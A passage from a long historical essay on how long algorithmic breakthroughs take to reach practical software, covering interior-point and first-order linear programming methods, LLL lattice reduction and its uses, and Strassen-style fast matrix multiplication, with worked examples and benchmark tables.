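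The patent delayed one small seller by perhaps a year or two but does not seem to have slowed the field for long. Researchers could get OB1's source code for free, and better methods soon replaced the patented one. Most of the new programs used primal-dual methods, which improve the plan and a set of prices for the limits together. Sanjay Mehrotra's predictor-corrector method, published in 1992, became the standard version. It first calculates a step straight towards the solution, then uses the result to choose μ and correct the step for curvature. Factorising the equations takes the most work, and both calculations use the same factorisation, so the correction adds little.

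In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Bixby calls KORBX a largely unsuccessful attempt to exploit the breakthrough. He dates OB1's general availability to about 1991 and says that it and better simplex programs put an end to KORBX. In 1994, *The Age of Optimization* described interior-point and improved simplex methods as part of inexpensive, readily available commercial software. The lag to general adoption was therefore at most ten years from Karmarkar's paper and at most 26 from the 1968 book.

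### The simplex method improves

In the mid-1980s, most people thought simplex programs had improved about as much as they ever would. Robert Bixby, who co-founded CPLEX in 1988, says Karmarkar's work helped revive interest in them. He describes how this happened with one airline model in the slides for a later talk, *Linear Programming* (Bixby 2022). The model has 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, exactly the same as the airline problem in the table above, so it is almost certainly the same one.

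The first version of CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without even finding an allowed plan. John Gregory of Cray Research then solved the model with OB1 in 1,200 seconds and recommended giving up on the simplex method. Bixby's team instead tried applying it to the dual problem, a mirror-image linear program in which each limit has a price. They also changed how the program chose its next edge, taking the one with the greatest improvement per unit of distance. Later, on a single Hewlett-Packard workstation, CPLEX 3.0 gave these times:

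| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Original simplex method | 27,765 seconds |
| Interior-point method | 1,400 seconds |
| Dual simplex method, simple edge choice | 2,440 seconds |
| Dual simplex method, improved edge choice | 273 seconds |

The interior-point time is about the same as the 23 minutes KORBX took on its special hardware, and the best simplex time is a fifth of that. So Karmarkar's theorem also helped people who never ran an interior-point method, because their suppliers improved the simplex method in response.

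The two methods also work well together. An interior-point method stops very close to the best plan but usually not exactly at a corner. Many users need a corner, because most large linear programs are the first stage of a problem whose answers must be whole numbers. The later stages solve thousands of slightly changed versions, and the simplex method can start each one from the previous version's corner. Commercial programs therefore follow the interior-point method with a crossover, which uses simplex steps to move the answer to a corner. Bixby and colleagues developed their first fast crossover while working on an American Airlines crew-scheduling problem with 12.75 million variables. They used five rounds of OB1 followed by five rounds of simplex, and the whole job took 247 seconds on a Cray.

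A large speedup was not always enough to win customers. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built an interior-point solver about 40 times faster than OSL, IBM's rival program, partly through better hardware. Airlines kept using OSL. The extra speed was, in Bixby's words, a "nice to have", and it became a "must have" when American Airlines and US Air considered a merger and had to evaluate their combined fleet quickly. OSL took three to four hours for each run and the new solver took five minutes, which gave CPLEX its breakthrough with airlines.

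### Where the 43,000-fold gain comes from

Bixby measured CPLEX's progress on a set of test problems. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster, and better machines made it another 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup was about 5.3 million times, enough to reduce two months of computing to one second.

To get the figure of 3,300, Bixby compared the original simplex method on each problem with the fastest of three methods: the original simplex, the dual simplex and the interior-point method. A user who didn't know in advance which would be fastest could get the same result only by running all three at once. The starting point was also the first release of a program that had begun as classroom software, so some of the gain came from fixing an early version.

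Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin, gave an often-cited example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

The 43,000 appears to come from a test Bixby ran on a single model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4:

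- The 1988 version took 29.8 days.
- The 1997 version took 1.5 hours.
- The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

That is a speedup of about 43,500 times. The 82 years is an estimate, obtained by multiplying 29.8 days by about 1,000 to account for the slower machines of 1988.

This gain came from decades of work on implementing the simplex method, which dates from 1947, and not from interior-point methods. In an earlier set of slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) identified the algorithm in the test as Dantzig's original simplex method. The figure is also about 13 times higher than the gain across Bixby's whole test set, so it is a poor guide to the gain on a typical linear program.

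Progress then slowed. Bixby saw no significant improvement in linear-programming algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a threefold gain for simplex methods on large models by 2022. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* estimates that, on average, algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster over those two decades and hardware made them about 20 times faster. The figures vary widely between problems, and they understate the algorithmic gain because the old programs could not solve many of the problems.

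### First-order methods on graphics processors

The newest competitor avoids solving large systems of equations altogether. PDLP, which researchers released in 2021, starts from a method that people originally developed for image processing. It keeps a plan x and a list of prices y, one for each limit, and adjusts them in turn:

x_new = P(x − τ(c − Kᵀy))
y_new = P(y + σ(q − K(2x_new − x))).

Here K is the constraint matrix, q holds the limits, c holds the costs, and τ and σ set the step sizes. P moves any value outside its allowed range to the nearest value inside it. In the workshop, a plan that uses too many planks pushes up the price of planks, which makes tables less attractive in the next round. The prices settle at $10 a plank and $20 an hour, where the planks and hours that go into a table or a chair cost exactly what it earns.

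Specialists call this a first-order method because it uses only slopes, not curvature. Each round consists mostly of two multiplications by K, which a graphics processor does very quickly with its thousands of small cores. Lu and Yang (2025) tested the separate operations in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* and found that the factorisations inside an interior-point method gain less from such hardware, by amounts that vary from problem to problem.

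The basic method is too weak for general use. It solved only 113 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy within 100,000 iterations. PDLP, which adds techniques such as rescaling the problem and restarting from an average of recent approximate solutions, solved 371.

PDLP spread quickly. Google added a version for ordinary processors to its OR-Tools library in 2022. Researchers released a version for graphics processors in November 2023, and the commercial solver COPT included one three months later, in February 2024. The open-source solver HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt followed in March, and FICO's Xpress in April. Gurobi announced in October that it would add one. Free code helped, as did the companies' existing customers, file formats and test problems. COPT's developers had published the open-source program that HiGHS used, and *cuPDLP-C* (2023) reports that it was clearly faster than the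 researchers' original. Work on free versions has continued with *cuPDLPx* (2025), which uses a newer restarting scheme.

Google uses PDLP to route traffic in its data-centre networks and has applied it to travelling-salesman calculations with up to 12 billion non-zero entries in the constraint matrix.

Lu and Yang report results for a strong graphics-processor version and Gurobi's interior-point method on the 383 problems. The times are averages that limit the influence of extreme cases. "Presolve" means Gurobi simplified each problem first.

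| Accuracy | Presolve | First-order method on a graphics processor | Gurobi interior-point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (10⁻⁴) | No | 8.6 seconds, 379 solved | 14.9 seconds, 374 solved |
| High (10⁻⁸) | No | 24.8 seconds, 363 solved | 16.5 seconds, 373 solved |
| Moderate (10⁻⁴) | Yes | 5.0 seconds, 380 solved | 4.7 seconds, 383 solved |
| High (10⁻⁸) | Yes | 18.1 seconds, 370 solved | 5.0 seconds, 383 solved |

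A customer would normally use presolve, and with it Gurobi's older method is faster on average. The comparison also favors the first-order method, because its graphics processor could do about 100 times as much arithmetic per second as Gurobi's ordinary processor and cost far more, and because Gurobi had to meet a stricter stopping rule. The first-order method does best on very large problems that need only moderate accuracy. On the 20 largest problems, even with presolve, it averaged 17 seconds to Gurobi's 31, although it solved 19 and Gurobi solved all 20.

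The companies found the same split in their own tests. NVIDIA reported that its version was faster than a leading conventional solver on 60% of the benchmark problems that both solved correctly, and 5,000 times faster on one large network problem. Gurobi found that conventional methods still performed better on most of its internal test problems. As of 2025, PDLP had become another option in the standard packages, much as interior-point methods did in the 1990s, but it had not replaced the older methods.

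### The 2022 maximum-flow theorem

Interior-point ideas have also produced a famous theorem with no comparable uptake. The maximum-flow problem, a special kind of linear program, is to find how much traffic, water or data can pass from one point in a network to another when each link has a limited capacity. In 2022 Li Chen and five colleagues proved that an algorithm can solve it in m^(1+o(1)) steps for a network with m links and capacities of ordinary size. The extra exponent o(1) shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so the running time is almost proportional to the number of links.

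Their algorithm is an interior-point method that takes a very large number of steps, each requiring very little computation. A step sends a little flow around a loop in the network, and an elaborate data structure finds a good loop without searching the whole network again.

The theorem does not appear to have reached production software. The extra factor hidden in the o(1) can be large at realistic sizes, the data structure is complicated, and existing maximum-flow programs are fast on most real networks. But four years is too short to rule out its eventual use, since Karmarkar's method may have taken five years to reach its first outside customers, even with a large company funding the work.

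## Lattice reduction

Lattice reduction finds short steps between the points of a regular grid. In 1982 Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published its best-known algorithm, now called LLL after their initials, in *Factoring Polynomials with Rational Coefficients*. They wanted it for factoring polynomials. It took nearly twenty years to become part of the standard software for that job, but other people found uses for it much sooner.

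László Lovász first explained the method in a letter to Hendrik Lenstra dated 12 December 1981, which Smeets, in *The History of the LLL-algorithm*, reproduces in part. That is the discovery date, and the lags from it differ greatly:

| Event | Date | Lag from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation that disproved the Mertens conjecture | October 1983 | 22 months |
| LLL-based attacks on knapsack encryption | 1983 | About 2 years |
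| Satellite positioning method of a closely related kind | 1993 | 11 to 12 years |
| Factoring in standard algebra software | 2001 | About 19 years |

### Short vectors in a grid

A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of a few vectors that point in independent directions, such as (4, 9) and (5, 13). These vectors form a basis of the lattice, and the same lattice has many bases. Reducing a basis means replacing it with one whose vectors are short and close to perpendicular.

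In two dimensions the procedure is simple, and Carl Friedrich Gauss already knew it. It subtracts from the second vector the whole-number multiple of the first that leaves the shortest result. If that result is clearly shorter than the first vector, the procedure swaps the two and repeats.

| Step | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 9), length 9.8 | (5, 13), length 13.9 |
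| Subtract once, swap | (1, 4), length 4.1 | (4, 9), length 9.8 |
| Subtract twice, swap | (2, 1), length 2.2 | (1, 4), length 4.1 |
| Subtract once, stop | (2, 1), length 2.2 | (−1, 3), length 3.2 |

With more vectors, an improvement in one place can do damage in another. LLL controls this with two conditions. Write bᵢ* for the part of the vector bᵢ that is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, and μᵢⱼ for the multiple of bⱼ* that bᵢ contains. A basis is reduced if

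|μᵢⱼ| ≤ 1/2 for every j < i, and
|bᵢ* + μᵢ,ᵢ₋₁bᵢ₋₁*|² ≥ ¾|bᵢ₋₁*|² for every i > 1.

The first condition means that subtracting earlier vectors would achieve little more, and the second means the same for swapping two neighbouring vectors. The algorithm subtracts and swaps until both hold.

The algorithm has to stop because each swap cuts a certain positive whole number by more than a quarter, and that number cannot fall below 1. In two dimensions, the number is the squared length of the first vector, which went from 97 to 17 to 5 in the example.

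Hendrik Lenstra's earlier method moved any very short vector straight to the front, which could make the lattices spanned by the first few vectors worse. Lovász found the better rule partly by experimenting with 1, √2 and √3 on a pocket calculator. "It seemed that the less greedy you were, the better it worked," he recalled. He was trying to close a small gap in the theory of the ellipsoid method, a galactic algorithm, and was not thinking about factoring. The algorithm that came out of this work is widely used.

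LLL runs in polynomial time. For n vectors with n whole-number entries each, it takes at most about n⁴ log B arithmetic operations, where B is a limit on the squared lengths of the starting vectors. The first vector it returns is at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. That factor is 1.4 in two dimensions and 23 in ten, but about 8 × 10¹⁴ in a hundred, where the guarantee seems too weak to be useful.

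### The Mertens conjecture

One of the first real problems used to test LLL was the Mertens conjecture in number theory. It concerns the whole numbers up to x that no square larger than 1 divides. M(x) is the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, from a table of the first 10,000 values, that M(x) always stays between −√x and √x when x is greater than 1. Most experts had come to doubt this, but nobody could disprove it. Herman te Riele had used several hundred hours of computer time to show that M(x)/√x gets as high as 0.86, and he thought a disproof unlikely with the methods and machines he had.

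The ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of many waves. In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, Odlyzko and te Riele looked for a place where about 70 of the strongest waves peak almost together. On the scale where the waves are regular, they expected the first such place to be at a number with around 70 digits, too large to reach by trying positions in turn. They turned the search into a short-vector problem in about 72 dimensions, and LLL found a suitable place. The LLL runs took about 10 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer, after 40 hours on another machine to calculate the wave frequencies to more than 100 digits. Odlyzko and te Riele proved that the ratio exceeds 1.06 for arbitrarily large x, although they could not name a single x that breaks the conjecture.

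Te Riele announced the disproof of the Mertens conjecture to Andrew Odlyzko by e-mail on 18 October 1983 (te Riele, 1985, *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture*), and the formal paper came out in 1985. The two men used much less computer time than te Riele had used alone, so faster computers were not the reason for their success.

Odlyzko and te Riele had no guarantee that LLL would work. In 72 dimensions, its proven bound allows a first vector almost 50 billion times longer than the shortest one, and a result near that limit would probably have been useless. But they found that "in practice it performs much better than it is guaranteed to".

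Under the two conditions, the perpendicular part of each vector can be shorter than that of the previous vector by a factor of at most √2 (about 1.41). The bound is loose because the proof assumes this worst case at every position and multiplies the factors together. Real bases mostly avoid the worst case, and a slightly smaller factor at each position makes the product much smaller. If the average factor were 1.05, the product for 100 dimensions would be about 125 rather than 8 × 10¹⁴. In low dimensions, LLL usually finds the shortest vector.

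### Factoring polynomials, nineteen years later

Factoring a polynomial means writing it as a product of simpler ones, as in x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). The established method, published by Hans Zassenhaus in 1969, first factors the polynomial using only remainders after division by a power of a prime, which is easy. It then looks for combinations of the resulting factors that form factors of the original polynomial.

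Klüners, in *The van Hoeij Algorithm for Factoring Polynomials*, gives x⁴ − 11 as an example. With remainders after division by 125, it splits into four pieces:

(x + 41)(x − 38)(x + 38)(x − 41).

A known bound limits the coefficients of any true factor to at most 33 in absolute value. All four pieces have a coefficient above this limit, so there is no factor of degree one, and therefore none of degree three. Multiplying x + 41 by each of the others gives x² + 3x − 58, x² − 46x + 58 and x² − 56, which each have a coefficient above the limit too. So x⁴ − 11 has no simpler factors.

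With r pieces there are about 2^(r−1) combinations to test, which is exponential. The 1982 paper avoided them. It takes one piece and uses LLL to find the coefficients of a true factor that contains it, since those coefficients form a short vector in a suitable lattice. Arjen Lenstra had noticed earlier that lattices could replace the search, but he thought the idea "cute, but useless" because the reduction methods he knew did not run in polynomial time. With Lovász's algorithm, factoring took at most on the order of

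n¹² + n⁹(log|f|)³

steps for a polynomial f of degree n, where |f| measures the size of its coefficients. Hendrik Lenstra was so surprised that he spent several days looking for an error.

Hardly any software adopted the new method. Most polynomials have few pieces, so the exponential search is short, and multiplying pieces together is very fast. According to *Factoring Polynomials over Global Fields*, the polynomial-time method needs the pieces to very high accuracy, which means reducing very large lattices. It does worst when a polynomial has no factors, because it must use the full theoretical accuracy to prove that none exists.

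In *Factoring polynomials and the knapsack problem*, Mark van Hoeij, a mathematician at Florida State University, used LLL only to decide which pieces belong together. The answer is a list of zeros and ones, a far shorter vector than a list of coefficients, and the size of the lattice depends on the number of pieces instead of the polynomial's degree. The program then multiplies the chosen pieces, as Zassenhaus's method does. Even a failed attempt usually helps by ruling out some combinations. Van Hoeij found that doubling the amount of information in the lattice made the reduction about six times slower, so his program adds it a little at a time.

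One of his examples has degree 190 and splits into 38 pieces. The old method quickly found a small factor made of two pieces, but that left about 34 billion (2³⁵) combinations. He estimated that Maple, a widely used algebra program, would take years to check them on his laptop, although known refinements could have shortened that considerably. His method factored the polynomial in 152 seconds. The two remaining factors had coefficients of up to 46 digits, which the 1982 method would have had to find directly.

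The older combination search had also been improving. Two years before van Hoeij's paper, nobody could factor P8, a well-known test polynomial. A better version of the search cut the combination step to an hour, and van Hoeij's method cut it to less than a second.

By May 2001, the developers of Maple, Magma, NTL and Pari were already switching to van Hoeij's factoring algorithm in new versions. Maple 7 factored one polynomial of degree 128 about 500 times faster than Maple 6. *Factoring polynomials and the knapsack problem* appeared in a journal on 16 October 2002, more than a year after adoption began. Developers only had to replace one routine, and users could keep typing the same factoring command.

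Van Hoeij gave no proof that his method ran in polynomial time. He and three colleagues later supplied one, with the same bound as in 1982, which Klüners, one of the three, believes is still pessimistic. Software makers had for years passed over a method proven to run in polynomial time in favour of one that was not, and they then switched to van Hoeij's before it had such a proof. *Practical Polynomial Factoring in Polynomial Time*, by Hart, van Hoeij and Novocin, describes a "25 year complexity gap" in the subject, because the best programs were much faster than the theory could explain.

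### Floating point, libraries and satellites

The 1982 version of LLL uses exact whole-number arithmetic, which is slow. For a basis of 100 vectors, each with 100 entries of 100 binary digits, the numbers in the calculation can reach about 20,000 binary digits, while a processor's ordinary floating-point unit works with 53.

Claus Schnorr and Martin Euchner developed a practical version of the LLL algorithm, published in a journal in 1994. It keeps the basis exact but calculates the perpendicular parts in floating point. This is much faster, but rounding errors can make the test for swaps give wrong results, and the program may then run forever or return a poor basis. In 2005 Phong Nguyễn and Damien Stehlé published a floating-point version with a proof that limited precision is enough, and the free library fplll builds on their work.

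Good programming also made a large difference. On van Hoeij's degree-190 example, Pari was about 15 times faster than his Maple program on the same laptop, which would reduce the time from 152 seconds to about 10. He credited compiled code and faster routines, including the one for lattice reduction. Nguyễn (2010), in *The LLL Algorithm*, lists Maple, Mathematica, Pari, Magma, NTL and Sage among the programs that include LLL or a variant. Van Hoeij's factoring method needs lattice reduction, so general adoption came before 2010, at most 19 years after the 1982 paper.

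Engineers working on satellite positioning came to the same mathematics. A receiver can measure its position to within centimetres by using the radio wave that carries the GPS signal, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres. It can measure the fraction of a wavelength very precisely, but not the number of whole wavelengths between it and each satellite. The possible answers are grid points inside a long, thin region, so a straightforward search takes too long. In 1993 Peter Teunissen of Delft University of Technology presented a method called LAMBDA, which first changes the basis to make the region rounder and then searches it. In 1996 his colleagues published a detailed guide to programming it.

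It is debatable whether LAMBDA counts as a deployment of LLL, because it uses the same kinds of subtraction and swap but is a separate algorithm. The work that led to LLL began in 1980, when Peter van Emde Boas asked Hendrik Lenstra how to tell whether a very thin triangle contains a grid point.

### Knapsack encryption

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the knapsack problem, the task of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The sender adds up a selection of public numbers, and only the receiver knows the hidden structure that makes the selection easy to recover. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* reports that the basic version could be more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main competitor, at the sizes people then considered reasonable.

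Odlyzko dates the final fall of these systems to spring 1982, when Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack on the basic version. Shamir relied not on LLL but on a theorem Hendrik Lenstra had circulated in 1981 about linear programs whose answers must be whole numbers. The running time of the theorem's algorithm was a polynomial of such high degree that nobody had programmed it when Odlyzko wrote his survey. People soon applied LLL, which ran well, to other knapsack systems, and by 1984 Ernest Brickell had broken the more elaborate version of Merkle and Hellman's system.

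A theorem that nobody had programmed could have such an effect because an encryption system depends on its users believing that nobody can break it, and they cannot see what an attacker has programmed in private. A credible argument may therefore be enough to make them abandon the system or to stop others from adopting it. A speedup, by contrast, has to beat the existing method at the sizes people use. For a break, the public announcement is then the date that matters most, as it was with the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, and the first working implementation may come later or never.

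Shamir's theorem was only one reason knapsack cryptosystems lost credibility. Researchers had already broken several of them in the late 1970s, many experts were suspicious of the rest, and a simpler classical technique turned out to be enough to break the basic version. An attack that is fast only in theory might have had much less effect on a system that people trusted and already relied on.

As a result, computing lost a fast option. Diffie observed in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that the public-key systems that still seemed practical and secure were all closely related. One discovery could therefore threaten them all. Shor's 1994 quantum factoring algorithm, which also solves a related problem, was such a discovery.

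### Standards built on hard lattice problems

Cryptographers returned to lattices in their search for replacements. LLL finds fairly short vectors, but finding very short ones in lattices of many dimensions seems to be hard, even for quantum computers. Researchers began basing encryption on that difficulty in the mid-1990s.

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first three post-quantum standards, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattice problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

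These standards came 42 years after the LLL paper, but that is not a deployment lag for LLL, since a phone connecting with ML-KEM never reduces a lattice. LLL influenced the standards indirectly, because cryptographers chose the number of dimensions and the size of the numbers by studying how well LLL's stronger descendants perform. Better reduction algorithms would lead them to choose larger keys, which take longer to send. The public key in the middle-sized version of ML-KEM takes up 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, a widely used older method that a large quantum computer could break.

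## Fast matrix multiplication

Unlike LLL, which works better in practice than its theorem guarantees, fast matrix multiplication works less well than its theorems suggest. Volker Strassen published the first such method in 1969. Fifty-seven years later, Sidebottom (2026) notes in *Fast matrix multiplication* that no hardware maker uses one in its default multiplication routine. Strassen's method saves time on large matrices, but chip makers have gained far more speed by building circuits that multiply matrices of numbers with fewer bits.

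A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a program pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. For two n × n matrices, the result has n² entries, each requiring n multiplications, for a total of n³. Computer graphics, physics simulations and language models depend heavily on this operation.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

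Cut each matrix into four equal blocks. Blocks multiply by the same rule as single numbers, so the top left block of the answer is A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. All four blocks together take eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications:

M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
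M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The four blocks of the answer are then

C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. They give C₁₁ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, C₁₂ = 22, C₂₁ = 43 and C₂₂ = 50, the same results as the schoolbook method gives.

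Each of the seven block multiplications can use the same trick on smaller blocks. A matrix with n = 2^k rows can be halved k times, which leaves 7^k multiplications of single numbers. Since k = log₂n, that is 7^(log₂n) = n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

If additions took no time, k levels of halving would make the multiplication (8/7)^k times as fast:

| Levels | Block multiplications | Ideal speedup | Block size when n = 8,192 |
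|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 instead of 8 | 1.14 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 343 instead of 512 | 1.49 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 16,807 instead of 32,768 | 1.95 | 256 |

But Strassen's method needs 18 block additions, compared with 4 for the schoolbook method. Shmuel Winograd soon reduced the 18 to 15. *On Why and How to Minimize the Arithmetic Complexity* (Mårtensson and Stankovski Wagner, 2026) reports that a later change in how the matrices are represented cut the number to 12.

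By operation count alone, one level of Strassen's method breaks even with the schoolbook method at about n = 15. Measured crossover sizes are in the hundreds or thousands, mainly because adding two blocks requires fetching both from memory to do only one operation per pair of numbers. Recursing down to single numbers would also waste time on additions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication*, put the total for full recursion at about 7n^2.81 operations, compared with 2n³ for the schoolbook method, and the two counts become equal only at about n = 670. Practical programs therefore stop after one to three levels and multiply the remaining blocks with an ordinary routine.

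### From 1969 to library routines

By the mid-1990s, IBM and Cray both offered a Strassen routine in the mathematical libraries for their computers, so first deployment came at most about 25 years after publication, and probably sooner. IBM's routine uses Winograd's variant with up to four levels of recursion. It is separate from the ordinary routine, so programmers have to choose it, and IBM warns that it can be inaccurate when the inputs differ greatly in scale.

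A small example shows why. Suppose A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 10¹⁶. The schoolbook method correctly gets C₁₂ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10¹⁶ = 1. Strassen's method first calculates M₃ = 1 × (1 − 10¹⁶), which rounds to −10¹⁶, then adds M₅ = 10¹⁶ and gets C₁₂ = 0.

Nicholas Higham's analysis made this loss of accuracy the standard objection to the method. The error is small compared with the largest entries of the answer, but it can be larger than the smallest ones. Sidebottom found that fast methods could lose up to nine orders of magnitude of accuracy in the smallest entries. Multiplying rows and columns by suitable powers of two beforehand usually fixed this and took at most 4% of the running time. This scaling did not help when large and small numbers were mixed in a particular pattern across the blocks, so a supplier could not promise the usual accuracy for every input.

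Programmers also believed that the method needed very large, roughly square matrices and a lot of extra memory. Huang, Smith and colleagues challenged all three beliefs in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* (2016), work they also published as "Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded". A simple one-level program stores up to 17 temporary matrices of half the original width and height. But an ordinary fast routine already copies blocks of the inputs into small buffers that fit in the cache. Huang and colleagues needed no extra storage because they did the additions during that copying and added each product to the right parts of the answer while it was still in the processor. On one core of an Intel processor, the matrix size at which Strassen's method became worthwhile fell from about 2,000 to about 500.

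The benefit shrank when five or ten cores competed for the same memory. Implementations of the ordinary method were also improving. On an Intel coprocessor running 240 threads, the new program beat the routine from BLIS, the open-source library it was built on, but by then Intel had made its own routine faster than BLIS's.

*Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020) then tested the method on a graphics processor, NVIDIA's V100, using 32-bit numbers. One level of recursion was up to 11% faster than NVIDIA's own routine and became faster at a matrix size of n = 1,536, while the best earlier program needed at least 7,168. Two levels were up to 19% faster but needed extra memory and became faster only at n = 7,680.

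### Why the standard routine still takes n³ steps

Memory traffic is the first obstacle. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, derive a condition for when a fast method should beat the ordinary one. For one level of Strassen's method on square matrices, it works out as

n > 26·F/β,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second and β is the number of matrix entries its memory can deliver per second. With the V100's published speeds for 32-bit numbers, this gives a crossover of about 1,800, fairly close to the 1,536 that Huang and colleagues measured.

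The same chip has tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers. They do about eight times as many operations per second as the ordinary circuits. Memory can deliver only twice as many entries per second, because each is half as long, so the predicted crossover rises to about 7,200. Faster multiplication hardware makes Strassen's method harder to use, because the method saves multiplications by moving more data.

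Shorter numbers also give bigger speedups than Strassen's method can. To match a factor of eight, Strassen's method would need about 16 levels even if additions were free, and that many levels would split a matrix with 65,536 rows into single numbers. According to NVIDIA specifications in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), two recent generations of the company's chips have exactly twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which is about the speedup five ideal levels would give. For NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip, *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) gives a ratio of about 4.4, equal to eleven levels. Real programs gain less than these peak figures because converting and moving the numbers also takes time.

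Strassen's method loses accuracy with 8-bit numbers because it multiplies sums of blocks, and the computer must first round each sum to 8 bits. Using a simplified model of this rounding, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* that every method with seven multiplications has a typical error at least 5/3 as large as the schoolbook method's. Strassen's original version has twice the schoolbook error, and each further level of recursion multiplies the error again. When they tested the best version on two language models with about 70 billion parameters each, it removed between 10% and 55% of the extra prediction error that Strassen's original version caused.

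The accuracy objection is weaker for longer numbers. Sidebottom combined several fast schemes on an Apple M4 Pro, including one that needs 40 block multiplications instead of 54, and compared them with Apple's own routine on random matrices:

| Matrix size | Number length | Speedup | Error compared with Apple's routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,456 | 32-bit | 1.20 | 42% |
| 3,456 | 64-bit | 1.36 | 58% |
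| 13,824 | 32-bit | 1.71 | 38% |
| 13,824 | 64-bit | 1.88 | 50% |

The errors were smaller partly because each block multiplication adds fewer terms. But random numbers of similar size are the easiest case for these methods. The program in the last row used two levels of the 40-for-54 scheme, which can save a factor of at most 1.82, so some of the 1.88-fold speedup must have come from running Apple's routine more efficiently. None of the methods helped below about n = 3,000 for 32-bit numbers or 1,728 for 64-bit numbers.

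Sidebottom thinks the most likely users are scientists who multiply large matrices of high-precision numbers, for example in quantum chemistry or climate models. Most of the money for matrix hardware comes from machine learning, which uses low-precision numbers. Standard programs for solving linear equations also gain nothing on the Apple machine, because the matrices they multiply are too thin. Huang and colleagues made the method work for thin matrices in 2016 by merging the additions into the inner loops of BLIS, which they could edit. Outsiders cannot do this with Apple's code because it is closed.

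### Tests on language models

Programs for language models improved in 2026 with SubCuber, a compiler that generates fast code for Strassen-like methods on NVIDIA chips. The table compares its best results, from *Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (2026), with the 2020 results and the ideal saving.

| | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 14% faster | 31% faster |
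| V100, 2020 | up to 11% | up to 19% |
| A100 and H200, 2026 | up to 12% | up to 22% |

One level is already close to its limit, so better programming can add little speed there. SubCuber was up to 16% faster than the standard routines on matrix multiplications taken from language models.

Zhu and colleagues, who include staff of Tencent and NVIDIA, tested FalconGEMM on 960 matrix shapes from three large models. For each shape, the program estimates whether a fast method will be faster than the ordinary one and uses the ordinary one if not. Because a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, the program can add up their blocks beforehand. On average, FalconGEMM was between 7.5% and 17.9% faster than the best standard library, depending on the chip and the number format. In whole models, prompt processing ran 11% to 18% faster.

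Fast methods suit the reading stage because the model processes many words at once. When a model writes its answer to one user, it handles about one word at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Zhu and colleagues' analysis implies that no fast method will help at this stage. They also report that FalconGEMM has 17% less error than the program released with AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for fast schemes. AlphaTensor's program uses fast methods too, so this comparison does not show whether FalconGEMM is as accurate as an ordinary routine. Zhu and colleagues present FalconGEMM as suitable for production, but no company appears to have announced using either program in a product.

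Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*, accepts that the field transformed theory but says it "still struggles to beat conventional algorithms in everyday computation". The results above support this for most users, although gains of 10% to 20% would be worth a lot to a company running thousands of chips. Ailon, Bercovich and Weinstein (2025), in *Changing Base Without Losing Pace*, propose replacing matrix multiplication inside neural networks with an operation that takes less compute and still runs on tensor cores. This changes the network rather than speeding up the same calculation.

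### The record exponents

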